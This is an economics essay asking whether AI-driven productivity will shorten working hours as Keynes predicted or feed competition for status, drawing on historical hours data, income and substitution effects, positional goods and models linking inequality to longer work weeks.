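# Will AI abundance bring more leisure or more competition for status?

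## Keynes's forecast and the ideas needed to test it

When machines let people produce more per hour, they can work less, buy more, or do some of both. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived an old argument about which they will do, because it may lower the cost of far more kinds of work than earlier machines did. The argument usually starts from an essay by the British economist John Maynard Keynes, *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930).

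Keynes wrote as the Great Depression was setting in, and he asked his readers to look past it. He predicted that in a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be "between four and eight times as high as it is to-day", provided there were no important wars and no important increase in population. He based this on compound growth, calculating that capital growing at 2 per cent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century. Technical efficiency was also improving by more than 1 per cent a year. So little work would then remain that people would have to share it out to stay contented: "Three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week may put off the problem". The fifteen hours were meant more for people who would miss working than to meet the needs of production.

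Keynes's forecast depends on dividing human needs into absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative needs, which we feel only because meeting them lifts us above our neighbours. He thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs and turn their energies elsewhere. He conceded that relative needs might be insatiable, because "the higher the general level, the higher still are they". But he based his conclusion on absolute needs alone, and he never estimated how much of people's spending goes to relative ones.

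Keynes's forecast was right about income but wrong about working hours. *The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) puts British output per person in 2011 at a little over five times its 1931 level, and *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) finds the United States on course for eight times by 2029. But British men still worked about 1,840 hours a year in 2011, while a fifteen-hour week would mean 780.

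A rough calculation from Crafts's figures suggests that if everyone in the Britain of 2011 had worked Keynes's week, output per person would still have been about 2.2 times its 1931 level, instead of 5.15 times. This assumes that everyone cut their hours in the proportion of 1,840 to 780 and that output per hour stayed the same. Having both Keynes's week and an eightfold income would be much harder. Starting from the 48 hours a week that British men averaged in 1931, output per hour would have to rise about 26-fold.

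Economists disagree about why working hours stayed so long. Kaushik Basu, writing in Project Syndicate in 2024, thinks Keynes underestimated the competitive drive for wealth and status, above all among the rich. Richard Freeman, in a chapter quoted by Econlib, thinks Keynes underestimated how strongly pay induces even well-off people to work long and hard. Friedman's main explanation is that the typical American family never received the gain that the averages show. Its income grew by 2.8 per cent a year from 1947 to 1973 but by only 0.3 per cent a year over the next four decades, and the American working week stopped shrinking at about the time this growth slowed. The timing suggests a link, but British men's hours fell by a further tenth between 1981 and 2011, when Friedman himself says inequality was widening in nearly all the rich countries. Unequal gains probably explain part of why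 American hours stayed long, but less of what happened elsewhere.

### Free time, redistribution and positional competition

These disagreements are about where the gain goes, and there are three main possibilities. The first is chosen free time, which people have when they turn down extra paid hours they could work at the going rate. A worker whose job has disappeared did not choose her free hours, so they should not count as fulfilling Keynes's forecast. The second is redistribution, in which taxes, public payments, public services or shared ownership move part of the gain from whoever first receives it to other people. The third is positional competition, meaning spending or effort that aims to improve one's place relative to others, so that one person's gain is another's loss.

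All three can happen at once, even in one household. A couple whose combined pay could rise by $20,000 might give up $5,000 of it by working half a day less each week, pay $6,000 more in tax that helps fund someone's pension, and use the remaining $9,000 to outbid another family for a house near a good school. Countries also mix the outcomes. The open-access textbook CORE Econ notes that people in some places have kept working as hard as before and consumed more, while people in others have taken much more free time.

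A policy can also deliberately combine redistribution with continued competition for status. Basu proposes an "accordion tax", which would take from people with above-average incomes and give to those below the average while leaving everyone's rank unchanged. He expects billionaires to keep striving under it because rank is what they care about.

### Why higher pay pulls both ways

Even a person who cares nothing for rank may not work less when pay goes up, because higher pay has two opposing effects. The income effect is the tendency to work less when richer, because free time is one of the things people buy. The substitution effect is the tendency to work more when hourly pay rises, because each free hour costs more in lost pay.

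CORE Econ's *Income and substitution effects on hours of work and free time* gives a numerical example of the two effects. A student with a 70-day summer break is offered a shop job at $90 a day. She chooses to take 34 days off and work 36, earning $3,240. Then a superstore offers her $130 a day, and she takes 30 days off and works 40, earning $5,200. If she had instead been given enough money to be as well off as in the new job, while still earning $90 for each day worked, she would have taken 41.5 days off. The income effect therefore adds 7.5 free days, and the substitution effect, which comes from the higher cost of a free day, removes 11.5, leaving her with four fewer.

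If the student instead keeps the old job and receives a $1,000 gift, she takes about 39 days off. A day off still costs her $90 in lost pay, so the gift gives her no new reason to work more.

The student's choice depends on her tastes as much as on the wage. If she wanted exactly $3,240, she would need to work only 25 days at the higher rate and would take 45 off. Keynes's absolute needs are like that fixed target, so he could expect hours to fall so far. If wants grow with income, the change in hours depends on how fast they grow, and we cannot work it out from theory alone. CORE Econ's *Explaining our working hours* attributes the longer British working year before 1870 to the substitution effect and the shorter hours of the twentieth century to the income effect. This explanation assumes that workers chose their hours.

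AI's effect on working hours depends partly on whether people receive its gains as a raise or a gift. If AI makes workers more productive and employers pay them accordingly, both the income and substitution effects operate, and hours could go either way. If the gain arrives as a dividend or a public payment, only the income effect operates, and people should want to work less. If AI competes with workers and pushes their pay down, an hour off means giving up less pay, but workers also have less income, so hours could again go either way.

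### Veblen, Hirsch and two kinds of scarcity

The student's summer does not depend on what other students earn. Three decades before Keynes wrote, however, the American economist Thorstein Veblen argued in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899) that people seek wealth mainly to compare well with others. They want at least as much as the people they class themselves with. Once they have it, they grow used to it, get little further pleasure from it, and start trying to pull ahead. Because everyone does the same, "no general increase of the community's wealth" can satisfy the wish, however equally the community divides it. People also need to show their wealth to win esteem, so they spend where others can see them, which Veblen called conspicuous consumption. A status good, which economists also call a Veblen good, is one that people value for how much of it they have compared with others.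 Veblen recognised that people also seek wealth for comfort, security and the power it brings.

Leisure can also be a status good. Veblen argued that the upper classes proved their wealth by abstaining from productive work. In the middle class of his day, he saw husbands working as hard as they could so that their wives could display leisure on the household's behalf. Competition for status produced both long hours and free time in the same family, so a fall in working hours would not prove that this competition had eased.

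The British economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He divided the economy into a material part, where technology can keep raising output per hour of labour, and a positional part, which consists of whatever is scarce in some absolute or social sense or gets worse as more people use it. As growth satisfies basic needs, people turn to positional goods, which growth cannot make more plentiful. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) sets out three results Hirsch expected. Crowding spoils goods that are open to everyone, as when each new suburb cuts the last one off from the countryside. Goods whose owners can exclude others go to the highest bidder. When employers choose among applicants, candidates get longer and more expensive educations to reach the same jobs.

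Hirsch's term "positional good" covers two different things. Claassen (2009) distinguishes goods that people want as signs of distinction from goods that are scarce because other people's use gets in the way. Tyssedal separates goods in fixed supply from goods valued by comparison. The economist Robert Frank, whose usage now dominates in economics, calls a good positional when its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. Factories can make any number of smart suits, for example, but if every candidate at an interview wears a better one, nobody gains an advantage. A stretch of shore with access to the sea is positional in Hirsch's sense but hardly at all in Frank's, because people want it for the swimming. It is a fixed-supply good, one whose quantity no technology can raise by much.

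A simple way to tell whether people compete for a good because its supply is fixed or because it confers status is to imagine twice as much of it. Twice as much shore would please more swimmers, while twice as many status symbols would make each one worth less as a symbol. Some goods are of both kinds, such as an Old Master on a banker's wall or the top place in any ranking, but the two sources of rivalry are separate. Tyssedal stresses that a fixed supply of desirable things is enough to produce wasteful competition even among people with no interest in status. Such people would still bid against one another for the shore, for example.

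Timothy B. Lee, in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth* (2016), thinks Hirsch's definition is far too broad, and sees no convincing case that a shortage of holiday homes in the Hamptons is a problem to solve rather than a fact of life. Education is the weakest of Hirsch's examples. He noted that jobs that once required a high-school diploma had come to require a degree, but the extra years of study are not all wasted if they also teach something useful. Tyssedal makes the smaller point that the competition is strictly zero-sum, as Hirsch called it, only when supply is completely fixed. A pleasant suburb, for example, can usually take a few more houses.

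### What AI can do in late 2026, and what abundance would take

AI systems can now do much of the work that people do at a computer, and can do it alone for long stretches. METR, a nonprofit that tests them, updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best models finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). They are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). OpenAI reports that its agents complete, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks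 lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models more ordinary office work from their own research group, such as graphic design and planning projects, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. The two leading models scored 65 per cent.

Abundance, in which most goods and services become cheap relative to what most people have to spend, would require much more. It probably requires transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most economically useful work and affects the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. All the tests above involve work at a computer. Cheap houses, meals and nursing would also require machines that act in the physical world, and the energy and materials to build and run them. Firms would have to reorganise around the new systems,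 and Hong and colleagues observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its test scores. Sellers would have to face enough competition to pass their lower costs on to buyers. Buyers would also still need incomes, since a worker whose pay fell by 90 per cent would gain nothing from a 90 per cent fall in prices.

### From productivity to free time

Higher productivity leads to more leisure only through several steps, and at each one the gain can go to someone else. The first step is from productivity to pay. Keynes assumed that people would share the remaining work and that fifteen hours of work a week would pay enough to live on. The British economist James Meade, whom Friedman contrasts with Keynes, also foresaw great productivity, but in 1965 he assumed that the proceeds would go to the owners of the machines. Automated industries would need few workers, so wages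 would sink and everyone else would be reduced to "an immiserized proletariat of butlers, footmen, kitchen maids".

People who receive a share then choose between time and goods, influenced by the income effect, the substitution effect and their neighbours' spending. Their choices affect prices. If thousands of newly richer households want to live on the same few streets, housing there becomes more expensive until most of them give up, and part of the gain goes to the existing homeowners. Buyers may also want some things because a person made them, which would create paid work for people that machines could technically do.

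Institutions affect each of these steps. Property law determines who owns the machines and the land, and taxes determine how much of the proceeds the owners keep. Laws and bargaining also determine which hours employers offer, and a worker cannot choose a four-day week if no employer offers one. American employees take fewer holiday days than Europeans, who, as Basu points out, have a legal right to at least four weeks of paid leave.

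## How rising pay has changed the hours people work

The claim that working hours have stagnated rests mainly on data from the United States after the Second World War. Paid hours per American aged 15 to 64 showed no clear trend between 1950 and 2013, so macroeconomists built their standard models to have people work the same hours however rich they become. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) goes further back and covers more countries, and finds that the American record is the exception.

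### A slow decline in most countries

Boppart and Krusell's longest comparison covers 25 countries from 1870 to 1998. Hours worked per person fell by an average of 0.46 per cent a year. That rate halves hours in 150 years but is easy to miss, because it takes only about eleven minutes a year off a 40-hour week. The earliest figures are extrapolations for every country except Britain, but the decline after 1950 was nearly as fast, at 0.40 per cent a year.

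American hours fell too over the longer run. Friedman puts the full-time week at 69 hours in 1830, 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. His figures barely change after that, but the series Boppart and Krusell use for workers outside farming kept falling by about 0.2 per cent a year until 2015. Hours per person held steady after the war largely because more women took paid jobs.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, collects data on annual hours per worker. The figures below come from *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table compiled by JILPT, a Japanese labour institute. The last column is calculated from these figures.

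| Country | 1985 | 2015 | 2024 | Average change per year, 1985–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2,093 | 1,719 | 1,617 | −0.66% |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,402 | 1,331 | −0.57% |
| France | 1,654 | 1,504 | 1,491 | −0.27% |
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,513 | 1,512 | −0.17% |
| United States | 1,882 | 1,831 | 1,796 | −0.12% |
| Sweden | 1,401 | 1,466 | 1,431 | +0.05% |

Countries measure hours differently, so the table is a better guide to trends than to who works most. It also includes part-time workers, so growth in part-time work lowers the average even if full-time weeks don't get shorter. The claim that hours have stagnated is clearly wrong for Japan, Germany and South Korea. South Korea's hours fell from 2,163 in 2010 to 1,865 in 2024. The claim is closer to the truth for Britain, where hours have not changed since 2015, and for Sweden. The decline of nearly half a per cent a year is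 an average over many countries and a long period, and several rich countries have recently been well below that rate. The decline may speed up again, since the OECD reports that workers' preferences shifted towards shorter hours after the COVID-19 crisis.

### Paid work, housework and free time

A shorter working week adds to leisure only if people do not spend the time on housework and care. Crafts cites American figures averaged over everyone aged 25 to 54. In 1930 men did 44.7 hours of paid work a week and 5.8 hours of unpaid work at home, while women did 10.1 and 45.9. By 1970 men did 40.1 and 12.0, and women 15.7 and 39.1. Men's total rose from 50.5 hours to 52.1, and women's fell from 56.0 to 54.8. After four decades of rapid growth, men did more of the work at home and women did more of the paid work, but adults of that age worked almost as many hours in total as before.

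Women's move into paid work continued for another thirty years. According to Fusion Magazine's *America is Still Working* (2024), paid hours per American woman rose by 36 per cent between 1959 and 1979 and by another 30 per cent by 2000. Men's hours fell by 10 per cent in the first period and hardly changed in the second. Once women's employment stopped rising, hours per person fell again, by 7 per cent between 2000 and 2019, entirely because a smaller share of adults had jobs.

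The most recent American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), in which about 6,100 people described how they had spent one day in 2025. Employed people worked an average of 5.02 hours a day, counting weekends and holidays, or about 35 hours a week. Paid work, housework and care together took 5.9 hours of the average man's day and 6.0 hours of the average woman's. But men had 5.6 hours of leisure a day and women had 4.8, partly because women spent longer on shopping, sleep and grooming. Television took up half of leisure time. A government shutdown stopped the survey for six weeks in the autumn, which may have affected the results slightly.

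### Free time over a lifetime

Americans aged 35 to 44 had 3.9 hours of leisure a day in 2025, while those aged 75 and over had 7.4. Much of the free time that growth has brought comes in old age, so measures of the working week don't include it. Crafts therefore estimated how many hours a British man aged 20 could expect to work for pay over the rest of his life, given the death rates and retirement habits of the time.

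| Year | Expected hours of paid work | Share of waking life | Expected hours of leisure and housework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 106,100 | 38.5% | 169,152 |
| 1951 | 100,366 | 35.1% | 185,406 |
| 1971 | 92,578 | 30.9% | 206,635 |
| 1991 | 84,008 | 26.5% | 232,437 |
| 2011 | 79,175 | 22.8% | 267,959 |

Time outside paid work in Britain rose by 58 per cent between 1931 and 2011. Crafts estimates that Keynes would have expected a rise of 53 per cent, using the population forecasts of his day and assuming a fifteen-hour week and retirement at 65. On this measure, Britain has already exceeded Keynes's forecast.

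Most of the gain, however, comes from living longer. In 1931, a man of 20 could expect 47.1 more years of life, including 4.7 in retirement. By 2011, he could expect 59.4, including 16.4 in retirement. He would work for about 43 years in either case, so his lifetime working hours fell only because each working year became shorter. Of the 98,800 hours he gained, about 71,900 came from extra years of life. The other 26,900, about a quarter, came from less paid work, which is the only part of the gain that Keynes had in mind.

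Men also spend more time on housework than they used to. When Crafts counts housework separately from leisure, lifetime leisure rises by 42 per cent, compared with the 56.5 per cent he thinks Keynes would have expected. He had to guess how much housework British men did in 1931, and other plausible guesses put the rise in leisure between 37 and 48 per cent.

Working hours fell similarly in Switzerland. The think tank Avenir Suisse calculates that a Swiss man who is a student today will average about 20 hours of work a week over his lifetime, while his counterpart in 1930 averaged more than 40. Much of the difference comes from starting work later and spending longer in retirement.

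Long retirements also help keep the working week long, because people have to save for them. Crafts gives the example of a worker whose pension is two-thirds of his final salary and who goes half-time at 55. He loses five years' pay by 65, then a third of a year's pay in pension for every year he lives after that. In total, he loses about 8.8 years' pay with the life expectancy of 1931, and about 11 with that of 2011. Few private employers still offer such pensions to new staff, but anyone who saves for retirement faces a similar problem.

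### How strongly hours respond to pay

Boppart and Krusell asked what tastes would lead people to cut their hours at a steady rate while their pay rose at a steady rate. They proved that the income effect must outweigh the substitution effect by a constant margin, which makes hours follow a simple rule:

hours = constant × productivity^(−ν)

Productivity here is output per hour, and hourly pay rises in step with it. The parameter ν (nu) measures how far the income effect exceeds the substitution effect. As pay rises, hours stay the same if ν is zero, because the two effects cancel out, and fall if ν is positive. Because income is pay multiplied by hours, consumption grows in proportion to productivity^(1−ν).

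The rule assumes that a person works until one more hour's pay is just worth the effort. Suppose her pay doubles. If an extra dollar is now worth exactly half as much to her as before, an extra hour's pay is worth the same as before, and she keeps her old hours. If an extra dollar has lost more than half its value to her, the extra hour is no longer worth the effort, and she works less.

In one common version of the model, an extra dollar is worth c^(−σ), where c is consumption and σ measures how quickly people tire of having more. The burden of an extra hour of work is proportional to h^(1/θ), where h is hours worked and θ measures how readily people change their hours. A worker chooses her hours so that the value of an hour's pay, w × c^(−σ) at wage w, equals that burden. If she spends what she earns, c equals w × h, and her hours are proportional to w^(−ν), where ν = (σ − 1)/(σ + 1/θ).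 When σ is greater than 1, ν is positive and hours fall as pay rises. With θ at 1 and σ at 1.56, ν is 0.22, so a 1% rise in pay reduces hours by about 0.22%.

The historical record gives about the same value for ν. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year while hours fall by 0.44 per cent, then 1.02^(−ν) = 0.9956, and ν is about 0.22. Boppart and Krusell use a decline of 0.4 per cent and get about 0.2. With ν at 0.22, each doubling of pay cuts hours by 14 per cent, for example from 40 a week to about 34, and raises consumption by 72 per cent, so people take most of the gain as goods.

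Crafts's British figures allow a rough check of the rule. Men's annual hours fell from 2,500 in 1931 to 1,840 in 2011. If everyone's hours changed as men's did, the fivefold rise in output per person means output per hour rose about sevenfold. Under the rule, men would have worked about 1,630 hours in 2011, some 200 fewer than they did. The actual fall fits a ν of about 0.16, so 0.22 may be somewhat high for Britain.

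### Why the best paid do not work least

Well-paid people once worked less than badly paid people, as would be expected if higher pay makes people want more free time, but they no longer do. In 1974 British men with more education averaged 320 minutes of paid work a day, including weekends, 36 minutes less than men with little education. By 2014 they averaged 332 minutes, 13 more than the less educated, according to the time diaries that Crafts uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 72 per cent of workers with a degree worked on an average day in 2025, compared with 63 per cent of those who had only finished high school.

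Educated British men still had 36 minutes more free time a day in 2014 than men with little education, who did more unpaid work. Educated men also live longer. Crafts estimates that a man with a degree can expect about 243,000 hours of leisure after the age of 20, compared with about 202,000 for a man with no qualifications. Even so, the reversal in paid hours is a problem for the prediction that higher pay will shorten the working week.

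Boppart and Krusell doubt that the comparison between high and low earners is as clear as it looks. They cite Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante, who find that, after allowing for age and year, people with higher wages work slightly fewer hours. Those estimates imply a ν of 0.18, close to the value from the long-run record. Boppart and Krusell also suggest reasons why the best paid might work long hours even if a general rise in pay shortens everyone's week. Some people mind work less than others, so they work harder at school and in their jobs and end up with higher pay. Others are working hard while their pay is temporarily high.

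Some jobs also pay more per hour to people who work long hours. A lawyer might earn $40 an hour in a job of 30 hours a week, or $60 an hour in one of 50 hours. The longer job pays $3,000 a week instead of $1,200, so each of the 20 extra hours earns her $90. That gives her a much stronger reason to work them than either hourly rate would. Higher pay for everyone would not remove this reward for long hours.

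### Why American hours stopped falling

Friedman attributes the flat working week to slow growth in family incomes, which he traces to wages. In 2013 dollars, the average hourly wage of non-supervisory workers outside farming rose from $12.27 in 1947 to $21.23 in 1973, but fell to $20.13 by 2013. He adds that some of the growth in output never reached households. Replacing worn-out and obsolete equipment took up slightly less than 10 per cent of American output in 1929 and nearly 16 per cent in 2013, and defence took up about four percentage points more than before.

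Under Boppart and Krusell's rule, with ν at 0.22, a 5 per cent fall in pay would have lengthened a 39-hour week by about half an hour. If wages had instead kept growing at 2.1 per cent a year, as they did before 1973, the week would have shrunk to about 32.5 hours by 2013. Stagnant pay is therefore enough to explain why the working week stayed flat for the majority. It does not explain the hours of people whose pay rose, who should have worked less under the same rule.

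Fusion Magazine puts more weight on slower productivity growth. Output per hour grew by 2.5 per cent a year between 1915 and 1959 but only 1.6 per cent between 1969 and 2019. The slowdown is too small to explain by itself why weekly hours stayed flat, since fifty years of growth at 1.6 per cent should still have reduced hours by about 16 per cent if pay had kept up. The magazine also argues that public pensions and disability benefits led Americans to take their leisure by leaving work altogether. Retirement accounted for 59 per cent of the fall in men's employment between 1967 and 2000. This fits the British evidence that much of the gain in free time comes at the end of life.

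The economists Edward Prescott and Richard Rogerson attribute the gap between American and European hours to taxes, which rose further in Europe. A tax on earnings means people keep less of what they earn from an extra hour of work. If the government returns the money as benefits or services, people are not much poorer on average, so the income effect does little to offset the substitution effect and they work less. Boppart and Krusell accept this argument but point out that if rising productivity by itself shortens hours, taxes would have had to fall to keep American hours steady. The tax cuts under President Reagan in the 1980s roughly fit the timing, but taxes would have to keep falling to hold hours up indefinitely.

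New goods may also explain why the American working week stopped shrinking. Avenir Suisse points out that few people would accept the living standard of 1930 in return for a fifteen-hour week, because they would have to do without a washing machine, a car or holidays by the sea. Some new goods also become hard to refuse. Friedman's examples are the telephone, which went from a luxury to a necessity once everyone else had one, and the car, in cities laid out for drivers. But this explanation requires new goods to have arrived faster after 1970, just as growth in most incomes slowed, and Friedman knows of nobody who has shown that they did. It also doesn't explain why hours kept falling in Germany, where people bought cars and telephones too.

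Friedman sees the same timing problem with the idea that people keep working because work has become more pleasant. In 1870, nearly half of American workers were farmers or farm labourers. Today about 1 per cent are, and more than a third are professionals or managers. But this shift was well under way long before the 1970s, while hours were still falling.

Stagnant pay for most workers and the entry of women into paid work seem to explain the largest part of the American exception. Rewards for long hours plausibly explain why the best paid did not cut their hours as their pay rose, as the income effect alone would predict. Nobody has yet measured all these causes together, and Boppart and Krusell do not settle how much each one matters.

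### When entertainment draws people away from work

People may also work less because their free time has become more enjoyable. In *Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change*, Rachel (2022) studies free, ad-funded entertainment such as broadcast television and social media. In his model, the income and substitution effects of higher pay cancel out, so a raise alone does not change hours. Better entertainment reduces hours by making free time more valuable.

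In a simplified model, a person lives on her wages and her satisfaction is log(w × h) + q × (1 − h), where w is her wage, h is the share of her time she works and q is the value of free time. Working more raises her satisfaction at a rate of 1/h through extra pay and lowers it at a rate of q through lost free time. She is therefore most satisfied when she works a share 1/q of her time, whatever her wage. If better entertainment raises q by 10 per cent, she works about 9 per cent less, and a 40-hour week falls to just over 36 hours.

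Rachel cites evidence that television greatly changed how Americans used their time in the 1950s and 1960s, and that the internet changed leisure in Germany in the 2000s. Mark Aguiar and co-authors have studied how video games affected how much young American men work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that Americans' leisure time on games and computers rose from 25 minutes a day in 2015 to 37 in 2025, and that people aged 15 to 19 spent an hour and a half a day on them. But socialising fell from 41 minutes a day to 35 over the same period, so at least some of the extra time may have come from other leisure rather than from work.

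Entertainment is unlikely to be the main cause of the long decline in hours, which began well before television. The American working week also stopped shrinking when most homes already had a television, and the internet did not start it shrinking again. Rachel's mechanism is better suited to explaining differences between groups. He notes that leisure has increased more in poorer American households than in richer ones, and suggests that free entertainment may be part of the reason.

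If he is right, better entertainment also slows productivity growth, because people who work less produce fewer new ideas and some of the research that might have made other goods cheaper goes into holding people's attention. Rachel's illustrative calculation suggests this could account for up to half of the slowdown in productivity growth over the past 70 years. The market also doesn't supply the right amount of entertainment, because producers earn what advertisers will pay for attention, which may not match what viewers gain. AI that made games, films and companions much more absorbing could shorten working hours even if nobody's pay rose.

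### What the historical pattern would mean for AI

If AI raised productivity tenfold and pay rose with it, a ν of 0.22 implies that hours would fall to 10^(−0.22), or about 0.6, of their present level. A 40-hour week would become about 24 hours, and consumption would rise about sixfold. To reach Keynes's fifteen hours, pay would have to rise by a factor of about 86, or (40/15)^(1/0.22). Boppart and Krusell put the long-run fall in hours at between 0.3 and 0.5 per cent a year, and small differences within that range have a large effect on the result.

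| Yearly fall in hours when productivity grows 2% | ν | A 40-hour week after a tenfold rise in pay | Rise in pay needed for 15 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.15 | 28 hours | about 690-fold |
| 0.4% | 0.20 | 25 hours | about 135-fold |
| 0.44% | 0.22 | 24 hours | about 86-fold |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 22 hours | about 51-fold |

The estimate for a tenfold rise is more reliable than the one for an 86-fold rise. Growth of 2 per cent a year multiplies productivity almost twentyfold in 150 years, so a tenfold rise is within past experience and an 86-fold rise is far outside it. The speed would be new, however. A tenfold rise takes about 116 years at 2 per cent a year but only 24 years at 10 per cent. Pensions, mortgages and working customs might not adapt that quickly, so hours could change much more slowly than the rule implies.

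Above all, the calculation assumes that pay rises as fast as productivity. If productivity rose tenfold but pay only doubled, the work week would shrink to about 34 hours. If competition from AI cut pay in half, people would want to work nearly 47 hours under the same rule, whether or not they could find the work. Pay may not keep up with productivity. In the United States, output per hour kept growing for decades from the 1970s on, while the typical hourly wage did not.

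The rule also describes an average person who can choose any number of hours. Many jobs are hard to divide, and *Labor Supply in the Future* (Krusell, Olsson and Boppart, 2017) concludes that when jobs can't be divided, a shrinking share of the population would work. An average of 24 hours a week could mean that everyone works three days, or that 60 per cent of people work 40 hours and the rest don't work. Some of those without work might have chosen a long retirement, while others might be looking for a job.

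Hours could fall faster than the rule implies if much of the gain reached people as dividends or public payments instead of higher pay. They could fall more slowly if competition for status took up a larger share of spending once other goods were cheap, because people would have more reason to keep working. In that case ν would be smaller than its historical value, which already reflects whatever competition for status took place as people grew richer.

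## How comparison with others can turn productivity into more work

Comparison with others can weaken the income effect. A family whose neighbours have also become richer may feel no better off, so an extra dollar can still be worth nearly as much to it as before. Economic models that include this comparison give very different results. In some, working hours stay the same as the economy grows, while in others people lose nearly all their free time.

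### Trying to keep up with the rich

Bowles and Park (2005), in *Emulation, Inequality, and Work Hours*, start from Veblen's claim that people copy those above them. In their model, a worker's satisfaction is

ln(w × h − v × c) − δ × h

Here w is her hourly wage and h is her hours. Nobody in the model saves, so she spends all of w × h. Her reference group, the people with whom she compares her own consumption, is richer than she is and spends c. The number v measures how much their spending spoils her enjoyment of her own, and δ (delta) measures how much she dislikes an hour of work. She stops working when the value of one more hour's pay, w/(w × h − v × c), has fallen to δ. Her hours are therefore

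h = 1/δ + v × c/w

Suppose 1/δ is 30 hours a week and v is 0.05. A worker who didn't compare herself with anyone would work 30 hours at any wage, because the income and substitution effects cancel out in this model. Now suppose a worker earns $20 an hour and compares herself with people who earn $100 an hour, work 30 hours and spend $3,000 a week. She works 30 + 0.05 × 3,000/20 hours, or 37.5. The table shows what happens when pay changes.

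| Change | Worker's hourly wage | Weekly spending of the rich | Worker's weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 | $3,000 | 37.5 |
| Everyone's pay doubles | $40 | $6,000 | 37.5 |
| Only the worker's pay doubles | $40 | $3,000 | 33.75 |
| Only the pay of the rich doubles | $20 | $6,000 | 45 |
| The worker's pay doubles and that of the rich rises fivefold | $40 | $15,000 | 48.75 |

The worker's hours stay the same when everyone gains equally, but rise when the gap widens. When only the rich gain, she works 7.5 more hours and earns $150 more a week, exactly enough to make up for their extra spending. In the last row, her pay has doubled, but she still works 11 hours more than before.

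The rich earn wages in Bowles and Park's model, but the formula for work hours depends only on what the rich spend. So if the profits from AI went to a small group of owners who spent them visibly, the effect on everyone else's hours would be the same.

This can happen even when people don't compare themselves directly with the very rich. Suppose three groups earn $100, $40 and $20 an hour, each group compares itself only with the one above it, and v is 0.1. The middle and bottom groups both work 37.5 hours. If pay at the top doubles, the middle group works 45 hours and spends more, and the bottom group responds to that spending by working 39 hours. Bowles and Park call this a downward cascade.

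Behringer, Gonzalez Granda and van Treeck (2022) report in *Varieties of the rat race* that weekly hours in the United States rise from about 27 in the lowest-paid tenth of workers to 38 in the highest-paid tenth. The formula predicts the opposite if everyone compares themselves with the same rich group, because c/w is largest for the worst paid. They suggest that the pressure to keep up is greatest just below the top, where people can still realistically compete. A cascade would also reduce the mismatch, because each group would be comparing itself with people only somewhat richer. Some badly paid workers may also want more hours than they can get.

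Most employees cannot choose their hours freely, although the model assumes they can. *Veblen effects, political representation, and the reduction in working time* (Oh, Park and Bowles, 2012) therefore considers the case where employers set hours. When the rich spend more, workers care more about pay and mind long hours less, so employers can offer longer hours without raising wages by as much as before. The result is the same as when workers choose their own hours, provided that the value of an extra dollar falls fast enough as workers' spending rises.

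### Do people work longer where incomes are less equal?

Bowles and Park tested their prediction using annual working hours in ten rich countries between 1963 and 1998. They measured inequality by dividing earnings at the 90th percentile by median earnings. They tracked changes within each country and controlled for anything that affected all the countries in the same year, as well as for output per person, wages, unemployment, union membership and women's share of jobs.

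A rise in inequality of one standard deviation, a measure of spread, went with 3.4 per cent more working hours, or about 61 hours a year for someone who works 1,800. The estimates imply that one standard deviation was about 0.2, as when the ratio of high to middling earnings goes from 1.8 to 2. Two other measures of inequality gave increases of 2.2 and 1.8 per cent. Taken literally, the main estimate means that unequal pay explained 59 per cent of the gap in hours between the United States and Sweden in 1992. The direction of the effect also suggests that people compare themselves with those who earn more rather than those who earn less. If they mainly wanted to stay ahead of the poor, a fall in pay at the bottom would let them work less.

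The link may not be causal, though. Long hours among the well paid could widen the earnings gap, and Bowles and Park could not find anything that had changed inequality without also affecting hours directly. They got almost the same result using the previous year's inequality, but this is weak evidence of causation because inequality changes slowly. Park's separate study of the United States is more persuasive. It found that wives of men with full-time jobs were more likely to work for pay where men's incomes were more unequal, and wives' jobs are unlikely to have caused that inequality.

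Inequality can also make people work longer even if they don't envy anyone. Linda Bell and Richard Freeman argue that when pay is very unequal, a promotion is worth more, so people work longer to get one. Bowles and Park reply that differences in average pay between industries also predict longer hours, although no employer rewards its staff for what another industry pays. They still think it very likely that both explanations apply.

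The size of the effect is also uncertain. When Bowles and Park used separate figures for manufacturing workers, their main estimate fell by about half, while the estimates from the other two measures of inequality rose. They also found that people in English-speaking countries worked about 295 hours a year more than people in Sweden and Norway because of lasting differences that the model doesn't explain. That gap is nearly five times the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in inequality.

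Later studies mostly find the same pattern. Tanninen and Tuomala's *Work Hours, Inequality and Redistribution* found that greater inequality went with longer hours in 12 countries, and Alexiou and Kartiyasa's *Does greater income inequality cause increased work hours?* (2020) found the same in 24. Oh and colleagues studied ten countries across the twentieth century and found that hours rose with the share of income going to the richest 1 per cent. Hours fell as workers gained political power, measured by how long all men had had the vote and how many people voted for left-wing parties. CORE Econ's *Work hours, free time, and inequality* treats the extension of the vote as the most important factor missing from the simple envy explanation, because workers who gained the vote demanded shorter hours through their unions and parties.

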